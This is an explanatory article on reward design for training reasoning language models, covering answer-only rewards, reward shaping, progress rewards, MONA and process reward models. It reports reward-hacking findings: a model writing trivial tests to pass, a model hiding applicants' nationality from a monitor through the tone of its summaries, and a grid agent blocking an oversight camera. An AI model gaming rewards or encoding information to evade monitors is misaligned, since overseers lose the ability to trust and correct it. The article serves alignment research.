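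### Why rewarding answers might favour sound reasoning

In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding answers that match an answer key improves a model's reasoning, even though the reasoning itself isn't checked. They assume that a solution with sound reasoning is more likely to have the right answer (probability $\alpha$) than one with unsound reasoning (probability $\beta$), that is, $\alpha > \beta$.

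If a share $p$ of the policy's solutions is sound, the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting this from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the expected GRPO advantages in a large group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

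Whenever the premise holds, the expected advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones. For example, suppose 40% of solutions are sound and all of these reach the right answer, as do a third of the unsound ones. The average reward is then 0.6, and the expected advantage is about +0.82 for sound solutions and −0.54 for unsound ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound reasoning steadily more common.

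Wen and colleagues responded to an earlier finding about pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled solutions has the right answer. An untrained model often catches up with its trained version as $K$ grows, which suggests that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its hardest verdicts by hand. On two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version for every $K$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

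When they repeated the training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) likewise reports that a smaller policy trained on answers scored much lower once graders checked its reasoning.

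### Guesses and errors that cancel

Human grading supports the premise but shows that the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be narrow. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final answers. The models gave the right answer to 117 problems (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) were sound throughout. All 58 sound solutions had the right answer, as did 59 of the 88 unsound ones, so $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is about 0.67.

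On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right, but none of them came from sound reasoning. If these had been training problems, rewarding answers that matched a key would have reinforced only unsound solutions. The grading was strict. A solution failed if it had one unjustified step, and inferring a general rule from a few examples counted as a guess. Guo and colleagues graded no solutions from before training, so their figures don't show whether training on answers made the reasoning better or worse.

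Even when $\alpha$ is well above $\beta$, the theorem only compares averages. In the numerical example, the unsound solutions might be split between a shortcut that always gives the right answer (20% of all solutions) and plain mistakes (40%). The average advantage of −0.54 then combines +0.82 for the shortcut, the same as for a sound solution, with −1.22 for the mistakes. Once training has removed the mistakes, every solution earns the same reward, so the shortcut remains. This would explain the flawed solutions that Wen and colleagues still found on questions their policy nearly always answered correctly.

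A policy also commits to a method before it is clear whether the attempt will succeed. Suppose half of its attempts are derivations and half are guesses. Of the derivations, 60% are sound and right and the rest fail, while 80% of the guesses are right. Sound solutions are then always right and unsound ones are right 57% of the time, so the premise holds by a wide margin. But the average advantage is −0.22 for a derivation and +0.22 for a guess. Training would reduce the slips within derivations but also make the policy attempt fewer derivations, so the share of sound solutions could rise or fall.

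In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition by analysing GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes. They found that bad responses die out if the checker accepts good ones more often than bad ones. If "good" means soundly reasoned, the two acceptance rates of an answer key are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. However, their model gives all bad responses the same chance of acceptance, and their experiments added artificial errors to the grading of Python programs. A reliable shortcut differs because it can earn the reward every time. The model also predicts that, among kinds of response with equal rewards, the one most common at the start eventually takes over. A shortcut that always gives the right answer should therefore displace the derivation if it starts out more common.

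*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing some training questions out of concern that the policy would learn to guess the answer within its reasoning instead of deriving it. The removed questions had yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, few possible results (such as the rank of a matrix), or an answer that is unusually common in the data, such as 0, 1 or π. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer-only rewards also explain why models guess and then verify on science benchmarks, but a training experiment is still needed to test this.

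Errors that cancel are probably less of a danger than guessing a small whole number, which can give the right answer on many problems. Two arithmetic mistakes that offset each other on one problem will usually give a wrong answer on the next, so a policy that keeps making them loses reward overall. In the runs on factual questions, habits that fitted many questions similarly spread further than single wrong answers.

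In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to check right answers from three models before training. The judge found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed near 30%.

This is compatible with the theorem. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning go from 28% to 49% of all solutions, and those with flawed reasoning go from 12% to 21%. But a constant flawed share conflicts with the rising share of sound reasoning that Wen and colleagues measured. The two projects used different policies and different judges, and such judges are unreliable. Ding and colleagues found that many of them flag trivial faults such as an unsimplified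 fraction.

In another trial, Ding and colleagues gave right answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. Scores on AIME improved more slowly at first but ended clearly higher. Rewarding flawed solutions seems to help a model while it can't yet produce sound ones, but hold it back later.

A policy may also write reasoning that it does not use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a policy's reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with answer-only rewards on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. On 19 of them, the reasoning had less effect on the answer after training than before. The effect reliably increased only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where the trained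 policy's reasoning had little effect on its answer and gave an outside model little basis for determining the answer, a policy trained to answer directly did about as well. The argument for answer-only rewards assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning, which was mostly untrue on those tasks.

### Rewarding steps in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared step and answer rewards directly in July 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, sampling five solutions per problem for 580 steps and changing only the reward:

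$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{process}}$ is the share of correct steps. A program, rather than a judge, checked the steps. It extracted the intermediate calculations from the dataset's reference solution and counted a step as correct if its number matched the expected one. It also penalized solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

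| Reward | Reported accuracy | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length (steps) | Share of rewarded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |

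Accuracy covers the 1,319 test problems, and the other columns cover 45 of them. The untrained model answered without written reasoning, so using its accuracy as the baseline overstates the gain from training.

Rewarding only the steps gave a reported accuracy ten points higher than rewarding only the answer. It also gave the least valid reasoning and the longest solutions, although the paper's abstract claims the opposite on both counts. The model trained this way had a smaller share of rewarded steps than the untrained model, even though training was meant to raise that share. These comparisons are rough because they use only 45 problems.

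The step-reward policy's 63.73% may not be an accuracy. Palandye and colleagues took their test results from the training software's average reward. With an answer-only reward, that average is the share of right answers, but with a step reward it could be the average share of matching steps. No whole number of right answers out of 1,319 gives 63.73%, since 840 gives 63.68% and 841 gives 63.76%. The answer-only policy's figure does match a whole number, 709. The ten-point gap may therefore compare two different quantities.

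If the gap is real, better feedback on reasoning is only one possible cause. When the policy solves a problem one time in ten, all five answers will be wrong in 59% of groups, and an answer-only reward then provides no training signal. Partial credit for steps can still distinguish those five solutions. The program also rewards agreement with one reference solution, so it would accept the calculation in the face-mask solution despite the nonsensical sentence around it, and could reject a valid method with different intermediate numbers.

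The mixture with 10% weight on steps scored 4.5 points lower than the answer alone, which Palandye and colleagues read as a sign of conflicting signals. When all five answers are right or all five are wrong, only the steps create differences in reward. GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, so the steps then determine the whole update, however small their weight. This could push the policy away from correct solutions that differ from the reference, but it does not explain why mixtures with more weight on steps did better. Each condition had a single run, so the drop may be due to chance.

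Results for models of this size also vary with the set-up. In the experiments on weak judges, rewarding true correctness clearly helped only one of two half-billion-parameter policies. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (*Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, 2025) had trained the same model as Palandye and colleagues on the same dataset with an answer-only reward, and reported fewer errors in its reasoning afterwards. But GPT-4o labelled those errors, and its labels were only 57.8% accurate on solutions that people had annotated.

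An experiment with one small model on one arithmetic dataset can show that the choice of reward changes how that model writes, but it is weak evidence about models that already reason well. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 top models had near-perfect scores on final-answer contests and did well in difficult proof competitions, but that models still frequently "proved" false statements.

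## When a reward on a step changes what the model should do

The arithmetic experiment rewarded a step when its number matched a reference solution. Most step rewards are one of three other kinds. A progress reward measures how much the step changed the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A correctness reward records whether a judge considers the step valid. An approval reward records whether an overseer considers the step a good one to take next, before anything has followed from it.

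A step's correctness, the progress it makes, and its merit as a plan can disagree. Suppose a policy is solving a geometry problem. Restating the given lengths is correct but makes no progress. An unjustified guess that a triangle has a right angle makes a lot of progress if it happens to be true. Introducing coordinates may deserve approval as a plan even if the policy later gets lost in the algebra.

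Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step is not necessarily more likely to lead to the right answer. To estimate that likelihood, developers usually have a model finish the solution many times from the same point and count the right answers. People or a judge label whether the step is correct. Some reward models predict both correctness and the likelihood of reaching the right answer, with a separate output for each.

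A step reward can help the policy find behaviour that already earns a high final reward, or it can change which behaviour is best. A theorem from 1999 distinguishes the two cases.

### Added rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential, $\Phi$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and everything written so far. In the notation of the online notes *Inverse RL*, the added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

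$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Over a solution of $T$ steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the policy reaches the state and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the designer gives finished solutions a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the total reward of every solution to that prompt by the same amount. Likewise, all continuations from any later state $s_t$ shift by $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the best next step stays the same. This technique is called potential-based shaping.

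For example, let $\gamma$ be 1 and let the potential be a judge's estimate of the chance of success. Suppose the judge gives the wrong solution a higher estimate than the correct one after each of the two steps it rates.

| | Solution with the right answer | Solution with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate after step 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Estimate after step 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
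| Potential after step 3 (finished) | 0 | 0 |
| Added rewards for the three steps | −0.2, +0.3, −0.6 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.9 |
| Sum of added rewards | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The right solution leads by 1 with or without the added rewards, so the judge's mistakes do not change which solution is best.

Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 0.5 for every step judged correct. The right solution, if all three of its steps are correct, receives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A policy could receive 3 by writing six correct but unnecessary steps and then a wrong answer. The best policy now pads its solutions, even though the judge graded every step accurately. This bonus is also a difference between two states, since each correct step raises the count of correct steps by one, but nothing is deducted at the end to cancel the count. Dividing by the number of steps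 would remove the incentive to pad, but it creates other problems.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based term can make a worse policy look best. They traced several well-known "bugs" to such changes. In an early shaping experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them indefinitely. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as much for each retreat from the goal as it had added for the advance.

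If shaping doesn't change the best policy, its benefit must be faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that keep running estimates of future reward, shaping produces the same updates as starting with estimates based on the potential.

GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the effect depends on how the trainer assigns credit. If it adds up all the rewards of a response, shaping changes every response's total in the group by the same amount. Subtracting the group average removes this change, so the updates are the same as without shaping. If the trainer instead credits each step with the sum of the unnormalised rewards from that step onwards, a step taken from state $s_t$ receives the answer reward minus $\Phi(s_t)$. In the table, the first step of the wrong solution receives −0.5 and the last receives −0.9, so the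 largest penalty falls on the step where a promising solution failed.

The theorem also limits what shaping can fix. If guessing earns the answer reward as reliably as reasoning does, shaping won't make reasoning the better policy. A step reward meant to teach sound reasoning has to change which policy is best, and the judge's mistakes can then make the wrong policy best.

### Paying for progress

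In October 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Rewarding Progress* that each step be rewarded for how much it changes the chance that a separate model, which they called the prover, reaches the correct answer. If $V^\mu(s)$ is this chance for prover $\mu$ from state $s$, the progress of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $V^\mu(s')-V^\mu(s)$.

How much the policy can learn from the reward depends on the prover. A prover that always fails on the problem has no chance of success before or after any step, and one that can repair any mistake has a chance near 1 throughout, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad ones. A useful prover succeeds more often from good steps than from bad ones.

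Progress rewards are closely related to shaping. At the end of a solution, the chance of a right answer is either 1 or 0, which is the answer reward $R$ itself. The progress along the whole solution therefore adds up to $R - V^\mu(s_0)$. If a trainer adds this to the answer reward with weight $\alpha$, the total is

$$(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(s_0)$$

The best policy is the same as with $R$ alone, whichever prover supplies the estimates.

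Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a general version of this result. The advantage function of any policy, the formal name for this kind of progress, can serve as an optimal process reward. Rewarding the chance of success after the step, without subtracting the chance before it, can lead to a worse policy. If a solution stalls while its chance of success is 0.9, rewarding the chance itself gives another 0.9 for every repeated step, whereas rewarding the change gives nothing.

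The cancellation depends on two conditions. The predicted chance of success for a finished solution must equal the actual outcome, because otherwise the policy can earn reward from the prediction error. Training must also pass later rewards back to earlier steps. If a step receives credit only for its own progress, the policy may learn to start approaches that the prover can finish but the policy cannot.

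Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress and used them to guide a search for solutions. The search was over 8% more accurate than one guided by outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. As with the earlier results on choosing among finished solutions, these gains came without training the policy.

### What outcomes can teach about steps

Jia and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes is only modestly harder than learning from step labels. Many researchers had assumed it was fundamentally harder, because a single number at the end seems to hold little information about the steps before it.

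They start with $n$ responses written by a reference policy, each with only its total reward. They assume that this total is the sum of unobserved step rewards, and that a known set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions contains the true one. The learner picks the candidate $\hat{r}$ whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

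$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average reward according to the fitted function, $H$ the number of steps, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

The data-coverage assumption is that $C(\pi)$ is not too large. $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all steps and states, of how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given state to how often the reference policy does. If $\pi$ often takes a step that the reference policy almost never took, the data contain little information about that step and the bound becomes weak.

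Earlier analyses often used the ratio for whole paths instead, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the reference policy chooses at random, and $\pi$ always takes the first option. The ratio for the whole path is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If the state does not depend on earlier choices, the ratio for any single step is only 2.

Training on the fitted rewards $\hat{r}$ selects for policies that score well on $\hat{r}$, including policies whose steps are rare in the data, where $\hat{r}$ may be far too high. The guarantee for the basic method therefore needs good coverage of every policy that training could return, not just the best one. Jia and colleagues note that a pessimistic method, which relies less on rewards estimated from little data, can relax this requirement.

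They conclude that if outcome rewards do worse in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithm rather than a lack of information in the data. This is a reason to look for better algorithms before paying people to label steps. The result does not show that current algorithms learn equally well from both kinds of reward, since GRPO does not fit step rewards and trains on responses from a policy that keeps changing. The bound also allows the required data to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as many responses.

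Coverage is also a bigger problem for text than for the ten-step task. In the formal description Pan and colleagues use, the state contains every token written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The ratio for the last step is then the ratio for the whole path, which raises the 2 in the example back to 1,024. Step labels have the same problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either.

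The theorem also assumes that the total reward includes everything the designer cares about. If a solution with a bad step reaches the right answer by luck and gets full marks under an answer key, the total reward doesn't reflect the bad step, and more data graded with the same key won't reveal it.

### The safety argument for judging steps

Shaping and the theorem both take the final reward as given, but the safety argument for judging steps starts from distrust of that reward. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out this argument in *The spectrum* (2022), also published as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning. They argued that developers should build systems from steps people can understand and supervise those steps directly, instead of optimising the whole system for results. People already trust many things on this basis. For example,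 engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument is partly practical, because the effects of a vaccine or a government policy may take decades to appear, which is too late to train a model on them. They are also concerned about reward hacking. An outcome measure usually records whether things seem good, and it may be easier for a capable system to corrupt the measure, for example by compromising sensors or institutions, than to improve the world. In their example of a business adviser, outcome supervision would reinforce decisions that looked good once the returns were in, while process supervision would reinforce decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who would use AI tools to help examine them.

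They acknowledge the serious difficulty that training a whole system on results can almost always improve any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced the structured systems that came first. Another objection is that human supervision is scarce and might be more useful for defining outcomes better. The argument also relies on supervisors recognising bad steps, which the judges in the earlier experiments often failed to do.

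### Approving steps without passing back outcomes

A policy that is rewarded for individual steps can still learn to pursue outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow it. So when a judge would approve several possible steps, the policy can learn to choose the one that leads to a higher reward later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to prevent this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer rates how useful a step is likely to be for the rest of the task, and training credits the step with this approval and any immediate reward, but with nothing that comes later. In state $s_i$, ordinary training looks for the action $a_i$ that maximises

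$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

while MONA looks for the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed together to obtain the undeserved reward. All the foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer, so the policy has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off only later.

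Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In both, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the test-writing task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and ran each method ten times.

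After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The tests were valid and the code passed them, so the measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, which sorted the list on this problem.

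No reward in either run favoured thorough tests. The judge would have given the trivial tests full marks under MONA too, but the model had no incentive to prefer them, because easy tests did not raise the reward for writing tests. The starting conditions were somewhat artificial, though, because Farquhar and colleagues told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what it tried during training.

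The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model first summarised a loan application, and a second model penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not, so the best average score without using nationality was

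$$0.7\times 1 + 0.3\times(-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly this score. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor almost never found a reference to nationality in either model's summaries. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote favourably about Welsh applicants, whom the labels always accepted, and more doubtfully about English applicants with the same finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

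The monitor's penalty did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model was already inclined to avoid the subject before this training. Arditi and colleagues later found encoded reasoning in a variant of the task with no monitor.

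### When approval depends on results

The loan task also showed that the source of the approval matters. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make a decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval in place of the overseer's judgment. The policy soon learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again, even though training still looked only one step ahead.

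Having another model finish a task and scoring the result is also the usual way to estimate progress. This gives useful information about a step on a math problem with a reliable answer key, but when the outcome reward is flawed, a progress reward includes the same flaw in the score for each step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval depend on whether the step seems good to the overseer, not on what happened after it. They also warn against basing approval on a prediction market, because its traders might foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and raise their forecasts.

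Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks in Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera should end the task after one box, but the agent can block the camera and collect the reward for two. With approval based on the intended behaviour, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When noise was added to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera every time at the start of training, so it can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

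### The cost of short-sighted training

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total. This was an advantage in the two language tasks, where the extra reward came from hacking, but when the outcome measure is accurate, lower reward means worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a mistake. An overseer who sees no merit in such a move would not approve it, so MONA would probably never learn it.

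The policy can still surpass its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each step, MONA's best policy earns at least as much as the expert. Any gain comes from choosing each step better than the expert would, not from discovering a long plan the expert could not have evaluated.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the test-writing task, a model could read the tests and write code that returns the expected output for each one. It could also write a step that persuades the overseer without being useful, because it still has an incentive to influence its own approval. Designers therefore need to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge well. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised more monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered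 too weak to justify the loss in performance.

Later replication covers only the grid experiment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-ran the simple version, which uses no neural network. For the neural-network version, Heath analysed the original project's released data. There, the agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This analysis confirms what the original data contain, but it is not an independent training result.

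In new experiments, Heath replaced the ideal approval with learned approval. One classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted hacking, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

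## Process reward models as the training reward

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a written mathematical solution, much as Heath's classifiers learned to approve moves on a small grid. Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues found that PRMs were good at choosing among finished solutions. Training against a PRM is a harder test of it, because the policy keeps learning to write whatever text the PRM scores highly.

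### How a PRM learns to score steps

Developers usually build a PRM from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. They split solutions into steps, often at blank lines, and train the model on a label for each step. Liu and colleagues give the usual loss for one solution as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\hat{y}_i\log r_i + (1-\hat{y}_i)\log(1-r_i)\bigr]$$

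where $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $r_i$ is the PRM's score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for a bad step adds 2.3 to the loss, while a score of 0.5 adds only 0.7, so confident mistakes cost the most.

A process reward model's score estimates either the chance of reaching the right answer or the correctness of the step, depending on the training labels. Lightman and colleagues collected the best-known correctness labels, which are public as PRM800K.

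After a mistake, it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps that build on it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, therefore treat the task as locating the first error. If $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct, the probability that the first error is at step $j$ is

$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

If the steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first error is most likely in step three, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

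To reward a whole solution, developers often reduce the step scores to one number. If the PRM estimates the chance of success, this can be the score of the last step. If it looks for errors, this can be the lowest score, but then an unfinished solution can get full marks. A solution that stops after one true sentence contains no errors, so even a perfect error detector would give it the top score.

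### Why DeepSeek trained without one

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reward for a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, depended only on whether the answer and format were correct. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to establish whether a step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and people cannot label enough of them. Finally, a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking samples and guiding search, but thought their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to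 justify the extra computation.

The account gives no measurements from these attempts. It cites Gao and colleagues, who had studied reward models that score whole responses, for the claim that hacking is inevitable. DeepSeek added that its failures did not show that PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models.

### Adding up the scores or taking the worst

Three months later, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed much of the hacking on the usual practice of crediting step $t$ of an $n$-step solution with the sum of the rewards from that step on:

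$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

Their method, PURE, credits it with the minimum instead. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

In practice they use a softened minimum. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

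and then add up the results as usual. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed nine-step solution from training. Its first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Their PRM marks a step as wrong with a negative score. The table uses $\gamma = 1$ and leaves out the baseline. Its last column uses a temperature of 0.1, as in their training runs.

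| Step | PRM score | Credit as a sum | Credit as the exact minimum | Credit as the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
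| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

Summing the step rewards strongly reinforces the planning, although the solution failed, and discourages every step of the calculation, including the correct ones. A policy trained this way learned to stop after planning, and when asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it listed seven possible steps without substituting any numbers. Taking the minimum instead reinforces no step of the failed solution, which is also what happens when an answer key determines the reward.

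The sum also grows with the number of steps, which creates the same incentive to pad as a fixed bonus for each correct step. The minimum removes that incentive but creates an incentive to leave steps out, because deleting a step can never lower the minimum. If the solution in the table had stopped after step 3, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. PURE therefore doesn't reinforce planning inside a failed solution, but if the policy ever wrote a response that consisted only of the plan, PURE would reward it.

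### Results with PURE

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, while the best earlier PRM in their comparison scored 56.5. They then trained three policies on about 8,000 competition problems from MATH. Their algorithm compares each response with the average of the others in its group, much as GRPO does.

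When credit was a sum, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not some problems also had a reward for the right answer. By step 80 the average benchmark score was around 30, below the untrained policy's 39.5. When credit was a minimum, training was stable for the first 200 steps, and the policies reached a given accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems in about 30% of the steps needed when training with an answer key. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. In the last column, the PRM scored every problem, and a tenth of them also had a reward from the answer key.

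| Policy | Untrained | Answer key | PRM | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later collapse. The 53.3% also depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged between 45.3% and 46.0% with each of the three rewards. The other two policies still scored about 2.5 points higher on those four benchmarks with the mixed reward, which is better evidence that a few checked answers help.

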